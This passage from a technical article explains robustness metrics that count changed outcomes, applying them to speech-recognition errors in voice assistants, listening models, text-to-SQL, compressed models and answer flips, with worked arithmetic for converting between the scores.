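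Träuble and colleagues set the cost of an I→I change to zero for simplicity, and acknowledge that it could have a cost if it disrupts later modules. Echterhoff and colleagues criticise this kind of assumption. A tester comparing finished systems can often avoid settling the disagreement by finding the cost at which the ranking would change. Suppose two systems have the same number of repairs on 1,000 changed texts:

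| | C→I | I→I | Total cost, apart from repairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| System X | 40 | 10 | 40 + 10·c2 |
| System Y | 30 | 40 | 30 + 40·c2 |

The totals are equal when c2 = ⅓. System Y is better if an I→I change does less than a third of the harm of a C→I change, and system X is better if it does more, so the tester only needs to know whether c2 is above or below ⅓. For a voice assistant with no later module, c2 is probably close to zero, so system Y is better, but c2 could well be above ⅓ for one with many handwritten corrections.

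Even that requires knowledge that the test set doesn't contain. Someone has to find out which modules receive the outcomes, what they do with a wrong one, and whether users notice. They should also set the costs before seeing the results, because in an example like this a vendor could choose c2 to make either system win.

A single penalty for each kind of change also averages over very different failures. Playing the wrong song and calling the wrong number are both C→I changes. The average is acceptable if the systems being compared fail on a similar mix of commands, but not if one fails mostly on music and the other on emergency calls. A tester can weight each command in advance by how much it matters that the assistant gets it right, and the scores will still use only judgements of "same" or "different" between outcomes. Making the penalty depend on how bad the wrong outcome is, so that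 it is larger for 80 degrees than for 19, requires looking inside the outcomes, and the scores would no longer be representation-independent.

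## What the scores showed for speech recognition errors

Kubis and colleagues' results on speech recognition errors come from 2023 systems, which were small models that each did one job, not the large language models that newer assistants use. The study is still useful because it includes all the counts of changed outcomes, which readers can use to work out why the scores came out as they did.

### The experiment step by step

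The test data were the 2,974 English test commands in MASSIVE, which has 18 domains, 60 intents and 55 kinds of slot. The experiment had four steps:

1. The researchers trained three separate copies of XLM-RoBERTa, a language model that had already learned from text in 100 languages. One copy named the domain, another named the intent, and the third found the slots.
2. A speech synthesiser read every test command aloud. They used two, FastSpeech 2 and Tacotron 2, to see whether the voice mattered.
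3. Whisper, a recogniser trained on 680,000 hours of audio, turned the speech back into text.
4. Each model processed both the original text and the transcript.

Steps 2 and 3 make up the back transcription. They require no recordings, so a tester can use any labelled set of texts. They also produce errors that a program inserting random typing mistakes would almost never make, such as "chants" for "chance". Kubis and colleagues acknowledge that the errors depend on the synthesiser and recogniser used, so the results may not carry over to others.

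The arithmetic used earlier for the domain classifier shows that Whisper altered 1,150 commands spoken by FastSpeech and 1,212 spoken by Tacotron. The results were:

| Model and voice | C→I | I→I | I→C | R123 | R1 | Usual metric, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| domain, FastSpeech | 133 | 14 | 16 | 0.858 | 0.876 | accuracy 0.92, 0.88 |
| intent, FastSpeech | 176 | 36 | 16 | 0.802 | 0.828 | accuracy 0.88, 0.82 |
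| slots, FastSpeech | 507 | 227 | 26 | 0.339 | 0.402 | F-score 0.80, 0.61 |
| domain, Tacotron | 104 | 19 | 10 | 0.890 | 0.908 | accuracy 0.92, 0.89 |
| intent, Tacotron | 134 | 37 | 17 | 0.845 | 0.875 | accuracy 0.88, 0.84 |
| slots, Tacotron | 509 | 233 | 26 | 0.366 | 0.438 | F-score 0.80, 0.61 |

The FastSpeech voice led to 28% more domain failures than the Tacotron voice (133 compared with 104), even though Whisper altered fewer of the FastSpeech commands.

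I→I changes made up 9–30% of all changes, with the lowest share for domains and the highest for slots. I→C changes made up at most 10%. Wrong slots were also much less stable than wrong domains or intents. With FastSpeech, outcomes that were wrong both times stayed the same in 77% of cases for domains, 67% for intents and only 18% for slots (49 of 276). The choice of score therefore matters more for slots. Leaving out the samples that were wrong both times raises the slot score from 0.339 (R123) to 0.390 (R13), but raises the domain score by only half a point.

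### Why slots scored 0.34

An R123 of 0.34 means that 66% of the slot outcomes changed, yet the F-score fell by only 0.19. The counts show where the difference comes from:

| Measure for slots, FastSpeech | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| outcomes that changed, altered texts only (1 − R123) | 760 / 1,150 | 66.1% |
| outcomes that changed, all commands | 760 / 2,974 | 25.6% |
| C→I changes, all commands | 507 / 2,974 | 17.0% |
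| loss of accuracy for complete sets of slots | (507 − 26) / 2,974 | 16.2 points |
| loss of F-score | 0.80 − 0.61 | 0.19 |

Most of the gap arises because the F-score is calculated over all 2,974 commands, while R123 excludes the 1,824 that Whisper returned unchanged. Much of the rest comes from I→I changes, which lower R123 but don't affect accuracy.

Kubis and colleagues suspected that whole-sample scoring was too strict for slots. It can't be the main reason for the gap, because accuracy for complete sets of slots fell by slightly less than the F-score did. But its strictness probably helps to explain why slots scored so far below intents, because both scores cover the same 1,150 texts.

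Spelling differences probably lower the slot scores too. If Whisper writes "ollie" for "olly", the intent model can still choose the right label, but a slot model that copies the name will return a different value. Some of the 507 failures may therefore be harmless, though the researchers didn't count how many.

### Can synthetic speech replace recordings?

The listening check mentioned earlier gives an idea of how often the fault lay with the synthetic speech and not with the recogniser. For a random tenth of the altered commands, the annotator judged which text was closer to the audio, without knowing which was the original. Kubis and colleagues repeated the check with Wav2vec 2.0, the less accurate of their two recognisers:

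| Voice and recogniser | Commands checked | Closer to original | Equally close | Closer to transcript |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FastSpeech, Whisper | 115 | 66 | 33 | 16 |
| Tacotron, Whisper | 121 | 73 | 29 | 19 |
| FastSpeech, Wav2vec 2.0 | 217 | 183 | 16 | 18 |
| Tacotron, Wav2vec 2.0 | 207 | 171 | 17 | 19 |

With Whisper, the audio was at least as close to the original as to the transcript in about 85% of cases, which the researchers consider acceptable. The figure rises to about 91% with Wav2vec 2.0 because that system made more errors of its own, so bad speech accounts for a smaller share. The same synthesisers produced the speech for both systems, and scaling each row up to the full test set gives 160 to 190 badly spoken commands, or about 6%.

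The "equally close" cases probably include many pairs that sound the same, such as "olly" and "ollie". Whisper clearly misheard the command in only 57–60% of the cases checked. The other altered texts still matter for an assistant, which must handle whatever text it receives, but calling them all recognition errors would be misleading.

Newer synthesisers may be more reliable. In *From Text to Voice* (Laskar, Fu and colleagues, 2026), two experts listened to 300 synthetic clips and judged that 97.7% of the clean clips and 94.3% of those with background noise kept the content of the text.

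Kubis and colleagues also compared synthetic speech with real speech. SLURP includes recordings of its commands by more than a hundred people in home and office conditions, so the researchers could compute the scores once from the recordings and once from back transcription. These are the values of R123:

| Recogniser and model | Real recordings | FastSpeech | Tacotron |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whisper, domain | 0.87 | 0.86 | 0.89 |
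| Whisper, intent | 0.82 | 0.80 | 0.83 |
| Whisper, slots | 0.43 | 0.36 | 0.39 |
| Wav2vec 2.0, domain | 0.65 | 0.78 | 0.80 |
| Wav2vec 2.0, intent | 0.59 | 0.70 | 0.73 |
| Wav2vec 2.0, slots | 0.29 | 0.30 | 0.30 |

Across all six scores, the results for Whisper differed by 0.03 on average and by at most 0.08. The researchers conclude that synthetic speech can replace recordings.

The paper's appendix makes that conclusion hard to accept in general. With Wav2vec 2.0, real recordings scored lower than synthetic speech in every comparison, by 0.09 on average and up to 0.15. Synthetic speech also made the two recognisers look more alike. Their R123 for domains differed by 7 to 9 points with synthetic voices but by 21 points with real ones.

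The training data may explain this. The two synthesisers and Wav2vec 2.0 were all trained on recordings from LibriVox, a collection of audiobooks, so the synthetic voices were probably easier for Wav2vec 2.0 to recognise than people talking across a room.

Even for Whisper, whose scores on real recordings and synthetic speech agreed closely, the real recordings probably led to more failures in total. The scores cover only altered texts, and Whisper probably altered more of the real commands, since it got about 16% of the words wrong in the real recordings but only 11–12% in the synthetic speech.

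A few synthetic voices also can't represent the range of people who use an assistant. *τ-Voice* (2026) gave voice agents customer service tasks in a simulated shop. Adding accents lowered the success rate of Google's agent from 45% to 44% and that of xAI's agent from 48% to 30%, so xAI's agent went from slightly ahead to well behind. Those accents were also synthetic, so the figures are only a rough guide to the effect of real accents.

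Back transcription preserved the order of the two recognisers and of the three models. It therefore seems good enough for finding likely failures before anyone has made recordings, but not for estimating how often real users will encounter them.

### Tracing changes to recognition errors

The scores measure how often outcomes change but not which recognition errors are responsible. Kubis and colleagues trace the changes as follows:

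1. **Align the two texts.** The Ratcliff–Obershelp algorithm finds the stretches that the texts share. What remains are the words that the recogniser added, dropped or replaced.
2. **Describe each difference as an edit operation.** Handwritten rules express it as a repair to the transcript, such as replacing "max" with "macs", adding an "e" to the start of "mail", or deleting "a".
3. **Mark the harmful samples.** The tester decides which changes in outcome count. To match R123, all three kinds do, and to match R1, only C→I does.
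4. **Fit a logistic regression.** This model estimates the probability p that a sample is harmful from the operations that its transcript needs.

The regression has the form

log(p / (1 − p)) = β₀ + β₁x₁ + … + βₖxₖ

where xⱼ is 1 if the transcript needs operation j and 0 if it doesn't. A coefficient βⱼ of 2 means that the operation multiplies the odds of harm by e² ≈ 7.4 if the other operations stay the same. The operations with the largest coefficients point to the most harmful errors.

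Kubis and colleagues compared the 20 most harmful errors, counting all three kinds of change, with the 20 most frequent. With FastSpeech, 14 of the most harmful errors were not among the most frequent, and with Tacotron, 16 were not. Writing "ollie" for "olly" and "mail" for "email" was common but was not among the most harmful errors for either voice. The most harmful errors included "chants" for "chance", "bowl" for "boil" and "may" for "email". A developer who fixed the most frequent errors first would miss most of the most harmful ones.

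The harmful lists are less reliable, because many of the errors on them are probably rare. One involves the name "Burnette", which may occur only once or twice in the test set. If an error occurs once and the outcome happens to change, it looks as harmful as an error can be. With FastSpeech, the domain changed for 14% of altered texts. Among 100 errors that each occur once and are no worse than average, about 14 would coincide with a change in domain, enough to fill most of a top 20.

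The published lists include no counts or margins of error, but comparing the two voices gives a rough check of their reliability. The voices share 11 of their 20 most frequent errors but only 4 of their 20 most harmful ones. Some of that difference may be real, since each synthesiser mispronounces different words, but it would likely also appear if many errors were on the harmful lists by chance.

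Errors that occur together cause another problem. If a user says "at six am" and Whisper writes "at 6am", the repair takes two operations: adding "six" after "at" and removing the "6" from "6am". Both are on the harmful list for FastSpeech, so one spelling difference probably takes up two of the 20 places. If two operations always occur together, the regression can't separate their effects, because only the sum of their coefficients affects the prediction. Coefficients of 2 and 0, 1 and 1, or 5 and −3 would all fit the data equally well.

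A tester can reduce both problems by merging operations that always occur together, ignoring those that occur only a few times, and checking the ranking on commands that were not used to fit the regression. Multiplying each error's harm by its frequency also helps. An error that changes the outcome in 20 of 40 cases deserves attention before one that occurs once and changes it.

### Grouping errors by the role of the word

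Later research has moved from classifiers to language models that call tools, and from individual words to types of words. Shapira, Chazan and Cohen (2025), in *Measuring the Effect of Transcription Noise on Downstream Language Understanding Tasks*, cite the 2023 study for back transcription but compare average scores at different noise levels. They repaired one type of word at a time in noisy transcripts and found that names usually mattered most for the task, while verbs mattered surprisingly little.

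*When Does an ASR Error Matter?* (Wang, Su and Xiong, 2026) compares outcomes command by command. It sorts pairs of tool calls into preserved (stable correct), harmed (C→I), rescued (I→C) and persistent failure (wrong both times). It doesn't use the six scores. Its four groups would be enough to compute R1, R13 and R13+, but they don't separate I→I from stable wrong, so they couldn't be used to compute the three scores that penalise I→I changes.

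To deal with rare errors, they group words by their role in the command. They took 210 commands and made one small edit to each for every role, such as changing "22" to "32" or "the" to "a". Every role was therefore tested on the same commands with the same number of edits. Separately, they looked at the errors that three recognisers made on 594 commands:

| Role of the changed word | C→I in 210 edits | I→C in 210 edits | Net loss of accuracy | Recogniser errors followed by a wrong action |
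|---|---|---|---|---|
| negation | 58 | 4 | 25.7 points | 20 of 42 (48%) |
| number | 51 | 5 | 21.9 points | 35 of 104 (34%) |
| name | 40 | 4 | 17.1 points | 37 of 128 (29%) |
| word that signals the intent | 30 | 4 | 12.4 points | 23 of 87 (26%) |
| other slot value | 24 | 4 | 9.5 points | 29 of 159 (18%) |
| function word, such as "the" | 8 | 2 | 2.9 points | 19 of 201 (9%) |
| other unimportant word | 5 | 2 | 1.4 points | 17 of 236 (7%) |

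Recognisers altered negations least often and unimportant words most often, so the most damaging errors were again not the most common. The roles rank in the same order in both experiments, but the last column is weaker evidence because a transcript with several errors appears in several rows, and some actions may have been wrong even with a perfect transcript.

Wang and colleagues also used logistic regression to predict which edits would cause a failure, but tested it on commands not used to fit it. They measured the result with ROC-AUC, the probability that the regression gives a randomly chosen harmful edit a higher risk than a randomly chosen harmless one. Guessing scores 0.5. A regression given only whether an edit affected an important word and several measures of the edit's size scored 0.73. Including the affected word's exact role raised this to 0.78. When they applied the same regressions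 to a second language model without refitting them, the scores were 0.69 and 0.74.

The improvement is modest, but a tester can apply these roles to a new set of commands, whereas a coefficient for "Burnette" is useful only if the commands include that name. The controlled edits avoid correlated errors by changing one thing at a time, but a real transcript can contain several related errors. The researchers list this as a limitation of their study.

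### Models that listen directly

Some newer models take audio as input and call tools without first producing a transcript. Laskar and colleagues tested three of them on 313 requests from Confetti, a set of conversations that require tool calls. Each model received the requests as text and in six synthetic voices. The researchers counted the cases in which a model made exactly the right call from text but not from speech:

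| Model | Accuracy with text | Accuracy with speech | Drop | C→I cases, all six voices |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini-3.1-Flash-Live | 73.0 | 70.4 | 2.6 | 229 |
| GPT-Realtime-1.5 | 64.0 | 59.2 | 4.8 | 254 |
| Qwen3-Omni | 62.2 | 60.4 | 1.8 | 329 |

Qwen3-Omni had the smallest drop in accuracy but the most failures. Six voices and 313 requests make 1,878 pairs, so a net loss of 1.8% would be only about 34 pairs. If the accuracy and failure columns measured the same thing, roughly 295 repairs would have to offset the other failures.

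The accuracy figures and the C→I count don't quite measure the same thing, because the accuracy figures give partial credit for text arguments that are close to the right ones, while the C→I count requires an exact match. The models also chose their words partly at random, so some calls would have changed even without speech. The study doesn't count I→C cases, so there is no way to tell from it how much of the contrast comes from repairs. Counting them would have taken little extra work, because the researchers already had both outcomes for every pair.

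A small average drop can also hide a very large drop on one task. In *Entity Binding Failures in Speech LLM Reasoning* (2026), two models fell to chance level on one kind of reasoning task when the input was speech instead of text, although one of them had scored 91.6% with text. Most of the other tasks showed gaps of less than 8 points, and two had slightly higher scores with speech.

In *The Cascade Equivalence Hypothesis*, Billa (2026) asks whether models that listen directly behave any differently from a recogniser followed by a language model. He compared each one with a pipeline of Whisper and the same underlying language model. Although this compares two systems on one input, it measures how often two wrong answers are the same, which also matters for the six scores. When one listening model, Ultravox, and its matching pipeline both put a news story in the wrong one of four topics,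 they chose the same wrong topic 96% of the time. Guessing among the three wrong topics would give about 33%. In 81% of these shared errors the transcript was correct, so the fault lay with the language model and a better recogniser would not have helped.

None of these studies of listening models uses the six scores, and applying them would require changing the definition. The scores cover only samples whose text the recogniser altered, but a listening model may produce no transcript to check. The sound can also affect the answer when the words stay the same. In one case from *Geometric Alignment without Functional Equivalence* (2026), a model answered "No" to a logic question spoken at normal speed but "Yes" when the speech was 20% faster. It also answered "Yes" when given the question as text.

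For such models, the simplest solution is to put every sample in D. This can raise the scores, and with all 2,974 commands in D, R123 for the 2023 slot model would be 0.74 instead of 0.34. Anyone comparing a listening model with an assistant that uses a recogniser should therefore score both on the full set of commands.

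## Other scores built from changed answers and lost accuracy

Most researchers who count changed answers study database queries, model updates, code generation or compressed models, and they use their own field's measures instead of the six scores. The five counts are enough to express nearly all of these measures, so a reader can convert one into another.

The examples use the domain classifier with the FastSpeech voice again:

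| Stable correct (nC) | C→I (n1) | I→I (n2) | I→C (n3) | Stable wrong (nW) | Total (N) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 939 | 133 | 14 | 16 | 48 | 1,150 |

On these altered texts, its accuracy fell from 93.2% (1,072 right) to 83.0% (955 right).

Some of the measures come from studies that change the system but not the input. For these measures, b(s) is the old system's outcome, a(s) is the new system's, and every sample belongs to the domain.

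### Relative robustness accuracy

Chang, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Dr.Spider*, test systems that turn questions into SQL. They perturb the question, the database or the query, which gives about 15,000 pairs of original and perturbed examples. Their relative robustness accuracy is the number of pairs a system gets right both before and after the perturbation, divided by the number it gets right before. In terms of the five counts, this is nC/(nC + n1), which equals R1.

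Some of these perturbations change the expected query, for example by asking for the eight youngest winners instead of the three youngest. R1 still works, because it doesn't use the comparison a = b.

Relative robustness accuracy and the two ordinary accuracies are together enough to recover n1 and n3. On 304 paraphrased questions that imply a database column by mentioning one of its values, Chang and colleagues tested a model called T5-3B with and without an aid that marks which words in the question match values in the database. The published percentages correspond to these counts:

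| | Right before | Right after | Right both times | C→I | I→C |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| without the aid | 201 | 152 | 138 | 63 | 14 |
| with the aid | 210 | 178 | 164 | 46 | 14 |

Relative robustness accuracy rises from 68.7% to 78.1%. Both rows have the same number of repairs, so the smaller loss of accuracy comes entirely from fewer failures.

The best-known figures from *Dr.Spider* use a different formula. The paper reports that even the most robust model's performance drops by 14.0%. That model's average accuracy fell from 76.6% to 65.9%, a loss of 10.7 points, which is 14.0% of the original accuracy. Subtracting this percentage from 100% doesn't give the relative robustness accuracy, because answers that change from wrong to right offset some of those that change from right to wrong.

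### Negative flips

The negative flip rate (n1/N), mentioned earlier as an alternative to R1 for regression checks, is 133/1,150 = 11.6% for the classifier's altered texts.

Xie, Lai and colleagues (2021), in *Regression Bugs Are In Your Model!*, applied the negative flip rate to language tasks. This is the share of all items that the old model got right and the new one gets wrong. They retrained a small language model, BERT, with a different random seed and tested it on recognising paraphrases. Its accuracy stayed at 86.03% on average, but the negative flip rate was 4.17%, so the retrained model must have corrected the old one's mistakes on an equal share of items. When they moved to a larger version of BERT on another paraphrase task, accuracy rose by 0.35 points and the negative flip rate was 2.82%, so the larger model corrected mistakes on about 3.17% of items.

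A negative flip rate can't be higher than the new model's error rate, which makes it hard to compare across tasks of different difficulty. Cai and colleagues therefore divide one by the other and call the result the negative flip impact:

negative flip impact = n1 / (n1 + n2 + nW)

This is the share of post-change errors that are new. For the classifier it is 133/195 = 68%. When Cai and colleagues replaced a parser of navigation and event requests with a larger one, the share of completely correct outputs rose by 1.3 points. But 3.3% of the requests newly failed, and these failures made up about a quarter of the larger parser's errors.

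The negative flip impact helps developers decide what to repair. The invented systems A and B, which each made 120 errors on 1,000 perturbed commands, have impacts of 20/120 = 17% and 90/120 = 75%. Perfect robustness to the perturbation would remove at most a sixth of system A's errors, so its developers should work on ordinary accuracy first.

Negative flip impact is a poor measure of robustness, however, because it depends on how many other errors there are. If the classifier had repaired 10 of its 48 stable wrong samples, its negative flip impact would have risen to 133/185 = 72%, even though it would not have failed on any more commands. *Positive-Congruent Training* proposes another correction, the relative negative flip rate, which divides the negative flip rate by the rate expected if the two models' errors were independent. For the classifier, this equals (1 − R1) divided by the error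 rate after the perturbation, or 0.124/0.170 = 73%, and the same 10 repairs would raise it too.

### Flip probabilities

Laban, Murakhovs'ka and colleagues (2023), in *Are You Sure?*, gave ten language models a classification task and then challenged each answer with a line such as "Are you sure?" They call this the FlipFlop experiment. The challenge leaves the right answer unchanged, so the first and final answers can serve as the outcomes before and after. The study reports three probabilities:

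- Any→Flip = (n1 + n2 + n3)/N = 163/1,150 = 14.2%
- Correct→Flip = n1/(nC + n1) = 133/1,072 = 12.4%
- Wrong→Flip = (n2 + n3)/(n2 + n3 + nW) = 30/78 = 38.5%

Any→Flip is 1 − R123, and Correct→Flip is 1 − R1. Wrong→Flip has no counterpart among the six scores. If p is the accuracy before the perturbation, the three are related by

Any→Flip = p × Correct→Flip + (1 − p) × Wrong→Flip

R123 therefore depends partly on ordinary accuracy. A classifier with the same Correct→Flip and Wrong→Flip but only 60% accuracy would change 22.8% of its outcomes instead of 14.2%, because more of them would be wrong and wrong outcomes change more often.

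In 67,640 conversations, the models changed 46% of their answers on average and lost about 17 points of accuracy. All ten were more likely to change a wrong answer than a right one. Models that changed more answers didn't always lose more accuracy. Command-XL changed more of its answers than PaLM-Bison (14.7% against 10.3%) but lost less accuracy (1.3 points against 5.5). Laban and colleagues attribute Command-XL's small loss partly to its low initial accuracy, which left less room for a drop.

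### Flips in compressed models

Compressing a language model, usually by storing its numbers with fewer bits, makes it cheaper to run. Dutta, Kwatra and colleagues (2024), in *Accuracy is Not All You Need*, compare models with their compressed versions using a measure they call flips:

flips = (n1 + n3)/N = 149/1,150 = 13.0%

This formula omits changes from one incorrect answer to another (I→I) for two reasons. Two models rarely produce exactly the same free text, so nearly every pair of wrong answers would count as a change. Users may also care less about a switch between two wrong answers. A better test of whether two answers are the same would remove the first reason.

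Dutta and colleagues report that including I→I changes would raise their figures by 19% on HellaSwag, 41% on ARC and 43% on MMLU, three standard multiple-choice tests. They call this larger measure AllFlips. It has the same formula as Any→Flip, so it also equals 1 − R123.

Flips treat I→I samples, which the system got wrong both times, differently from all six scores. Flips count these samples as unchanged and keep them in the denominator, whereas R13 removes them. For the classifier, 1 − R13 is 149/1,088 = 13.7%, slightly more than the 13.0% for flips. The gap can be much larger for a system that is usually wrong.

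*ReCode* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2022), a test of models that write computer programs, uses the same formula and calls it Robust Relative. It counts a repair against the model because solving a problem only after someone rewords it is arguably not robust behaviour. The formula (n1 + n3)/N applies when each problem has one perturbed version and the model answers each version once. With several versions, a problem the model originally solved counts as C→I if the model fails any of them, and a problem it originally failed counts as I→C if it solves any of them.

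Their results show that a model can score well when most of its answers are incorrect. After changes to the descriptions of the programs to be written, GPT-J had the lowest (best) Robust Relative of nine models, at 11.0%, and the largest CodeGen model had the highest, at 35.4%. But GPT-J solved only 12.2% of the original problems and 3.7% in every perturbed version, compared with 30.5% and 12.8% for the CodeGen model. A model that solves few problems has few solutions to lose, and its faulty programs can change completely without affecting the score. Wang and colleagues recommend also reporting the share of problems solved in every version.

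### Why accuracy can stay still while answers change

Across six ways of compressing models and seven tasks, Dutta and colleagues found that accuracy fell by at most about 2%, but up to 13.6% of answers flipped between right and wrong. It may seem odd that wrong answers became right almost as often as right answers became wrong, since each question has several wrong answers but only one right one.

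Their explanation is that models are less sure of their wrong answers. When a model answers wrongly, its top two options tend to be closer in probability, so a small disturbance is more likely to swap them. In their test, compressing Llama2-70B to 4 bits changed 5.0% of its right answers on MMLU and 13.2% of its wrong ones.

The flip probabilities give the exact condition for accuracy to stay the same. If r is the share of changed wrong answers that become right, failures and repairs cancel when

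p × Correct→Flip = (1 − p) × Wrong→Flip × r

For the classifier, r is 16/30, so the condition is 0.124p = 0.205(1 − p), which gives p = 62%. A classifier with the same rates but an accuracy of 62% instead of 93% would have lost no accuracy. Unchanged accuracy may therefore reflect a system's starting accuracy more than its stability.

Whether flips matter to users is less certain. Dutta and colleagues also had GPT-4 grade the compressed models' free-text answers in 80 two-turn conversations. With 4-bit compression, Llama2-70B's score fell from 7.43 to 7.02, although its accuracy on MMLU changed by less than 1%. The same compression raised Llama2-13B's score from 6.52 to 6.81, a rise they attribute to noise in the grading. If noise can account for that rise of 0.29, the larger model's fall of 0.41 is fairly weak evidence that flips matter to users.

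*Sirius-Tiamat* (2026), which studies how far a decision model can shrink before its decisions change, adopts the flips measure from Dutta and colleagues. The paper describes flips as the share of answers that change, which, taken literally, would include I→I. Anyone comparing flip rates from two papers should therefore check the formula in each.

*One Checkpoint, Four Converters* (2026) reports the flip rate next to the change in accuracy for models converted to run on users' devices. In four image models, restoring full-precision arithmetic to every compressed operation repaired 96% to 99.5% of the flips and added at most 0.5% new ones. In this study, small gaps in probability didn't always explain the flips. These gaps helped locate flips when a conversion preserved accuracy, but they were no better than picking inputs at random for some conversions that changed a large share of the answers.

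### Performance drop rate

Another group of measures starts from the loss of accuracy. Ackerman, Rabinovich and colleagues (2024), in *A Novel Metric for Measuring the Robustness of Large Language Models*, describe the most common one, the performance drop rate (PDR), which they credit to Zhu and colleagues (2023):

PDR = 1 − score after / score before

Using the classifier's overall accuracies as the scores gives 1 − 955/1,072 = 10.9%. In terms of the five counts, the formula is (n1 − n3)/(nC + n1), the same as for the headline figure in *Dr.Spider*. *ReCode*'s version, Robust Drop, also reduces to this formula when each problem has one perturbed version and one answer to it.

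Ackerman and colleagues compute the PDR separately for each original input, using the average score of its perturbed versions as the score after, and then average over inputs. They identify two faults:

- **It is asymmetric.** A fall from 0.8 to 0.1 gives a PDR of 0.875, but a rise from 0.1 to 0.8 gives −7. One large improvement can outweigh eight equally large losses.
- **It is undefined when the score before is zero and the score after is not.** Researchers then have to drop the input, which biases the average.

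The second fault is the serious one when answers are simply right or wrong. A single original answer then scores 0 or 1, so a rise from 0.1 to 0.8 can't occur. But every repair starts from zero, so every repair drops out. If both scores are zero, Ackerman and colleagues set the PDR to 0. The average for the classifier is then

n1/(N − n3) = 133/1,134 = 11.7%

This has the same domain as R12 but counts only C→I changes. The PDR of the overall accuracies is lower, at 10.9%, because repairs offset failures in that calculation. A paper that reports a performance drop rate should therefore state which one it uses.

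### Cohen's h

Ackerman and colleagues propose replacing the PDR with Cohen's h, a standard measure of the difference between two proportions:

h = ψ(score after) − ψ(score before), where ψ(x) = 2 arcsin(√x)

It runs from −π to π, and they divide it by π so that it runs from −1 to 1. For the fall from 0.8 to 0.1:

- ψ(0.8) = 2.214 and ψ(0.1) = 0.644
- h = 0.644 − 2.214 = −1.571
- normalised h = −1.571/π = −0.5

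The rise from 0.1 to 0.8 gives +0.5, so the measure is symmetric. It is also defined for every pair of scores, including pairs that start from zero.

The arcsine gives more weight to differences near 0 and 1, where they are easier to detect statistically. A fall from 1.0 to 0.8 gives a normalised h of −0.295, while an equal fall from 0.8 to 0.6 gives −0.141. A score of 0.8 would have to drop to about 0.36 to give the same h as the first fall.

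This weighting disappears when each input has one perturbed version and each answer is right or wrong. Since ψ(0) = 0 and ψ(1) = π, only three values are possible:

| Score before | Score after | Kind | Normalised h |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | stable correct | 0 |
| 1 | 0 | C→I | −1 |
| 0 | 1 | I→C | +1 |
| 0 | 0 | I→I or stable wrong | 0 |

Averaging over all samples gives

mean h = (n3 − n1)/N = −117/1,150 = −0.102

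mean absolute h = (n1 + n3)/N = 149/1,150 = 0.130

The first is the difference in accuracy. The second is the share of samples whose correctness changed, so it is identical to flips and to Robust Relative with one perturbed version.

Ackerman and colleagues see an advantage in the conventional labels for Cohen's h. On the normalised scale, an effect is "very small" below 0.064, "small" from 0.064 to 0.159 and "medium" above that. These labels are a weak guide for an assistant. A fall in accuracy from 99% to 93% would count as very small in the simple case above, although seven times as many commands would fail.

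### What seven models showed

Ackerman and colleagues tested seven open models with 11 to 70 billion parameters on three datasets: PopQA (factual questions), BoolQ (yes-or-no questions about a passage) and SIGA (statements to classify as abusive or not towards a social group). They varied the inputs by changing case and punctuation, introducing typing errors and paraphrasing. For BoolQ, they also added a randomly chosen extra passage. This gave about 254,000 inputs, including the originals.

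In the 21 combinations of model and dataset, mean h was between 0 and −0.07, and only one value was large enough to count as small. Mean absolute h was between 0.04 and 0.18, and most values counted as small. The models had therefore changed in both directions, and much of the change had cancelled out. Four rows show the range:

| Model and dataset | Accuracy before | Accuracy after | Mean h | Mean absolute h |
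|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flan-UL2, BoolQ | 0.97 | 0.95 | −0.04 | 0.04 |
| Llama3-Instruct, PopQA | 0.37 | 0.33 | −0.04 | 0.15 |
| Granite-Chat, SIGA | 0.71 | 0.67 | −0.04 | 0.18 |
| Llama2-Chat, SIGA | 0.81 | 0.78 | −0.07 | 0.16 |

The first three rows have the same mean h but very different amounts of change. Only 3% of Flan-UL2's original answers were wrong, so almost all its changes were losses of correct answers.

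Part of the finding follows from arithmetic, because an average of absolute values is never smaller than the absolute value of the ordinary average. The absolute values also overstate how many answers changed. Each original had several perturbed versions, and if the model gets one version in ten wrong, normalised h is −0.20 rather than −0.10. This probably explains the last row, where accuracy fell by 3 points but mean h is −0.07.

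The score misses changes from one incorrect answer to another (I→I), and this affects PopQA most. Flan-T5-XXL looks like one of the most robust models there, with a mean absolute h of 0.06, but it answered only 13% of the original questions correctly. Its wrong answers could have changed on every rewording without affecting the score. BoolQ and SIGA have only two possible answers, so a model can't make an I→I change if it always gives one of the two.

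The choice between the two averages can also reverse a conclusion. Ackerman and colleagues write that paraphrases lowered Llama3's performance more than superficial edits did on all three datasets. But on PopQA, its accuracy fell from 0.37 to 0.34 with paraphrases and to 0.32 with superficial edits. Paraphrases had the larger effect only in mean absolute h, at 0.15 compared with 0.12, because they changed more answers.

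All seven models date from 2024 or earlier, so these figures don't show how robust current models are, though the arithmetic behind them applies to any system.

### Converting between the scores

In the table, "counted" means a change adds to the numerator. "Diluting" means it appears only in the denominator, as a stable sample would, and "left out" means it appears in neither. "Offsetting" means a repair cancels a failure. The formulas assume one perturbed version of each input and one answer to each version. Higher is better for relative robustness accuracy and mean h, and lower for the rest.

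| Score | Formula | I→I | I→C | Domain | Classifier |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Relative robustness accuracy (R1) | nC / (nC + n1) | left out | left out | right before | 87.6% |
| Correct→Flip (1 − R1) | n1 / (nC + n1) | left out | left out | right before | 12.4% |
| Wrong→Flip | (n2 + n3) / (n2 + n3 + nW) | counted | counted | wrong before | 38.5% |
| Any→Flip, AllFlips (1 − R123) | (n1 + n2 + n3) / N | counted | counted | all samples | 14.2% |
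| Flips, Robust Relative, mean absolute h | (n1 + n3) / N | diluting | counted | all samples | 13.0% |
| Negative flip rate | n1 / N | diluting | diluting | all samples | 11.6% |
| Negative flip impact | n1 / (n1 + n2 + nW) | diluting | left out | wrong after | 68.2% |
| PDR, averaged over inputs | n1 / (N − n3) | diluting | left out | all except repairs | 11.7% |
| PDR of overall accuracies, Robust Drop | (n1 − n3) / (nC + n1) | left out | offsetting | right before, plus repairs in the numerator | 10.9% |
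| Mean h (difference in accuracy) | (n3 − n1) / N | diluting | offsetting | all samples | −10.2% |

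## Scoring several perturbations of the same input

People can ask for eighteen degrees in dozens of ways, and a system may handle one rewording and fail on another. A score that compares the original text with a single perturbed text therefore depends on which perturbation the tester chose. The results of Faghih and colleagues show how much a single comparison can miss. For GPT-4.1 on GSM8K, a set of grade-school maths problems, the grade for the original question differed from the most common grade for only 3% of questions, but 15% of questions received at least two different grades across their wordings. For Qwen-3 1.7B on TruthfulQA, the corresponding figures were 23%, as reported earlier, and 39%.

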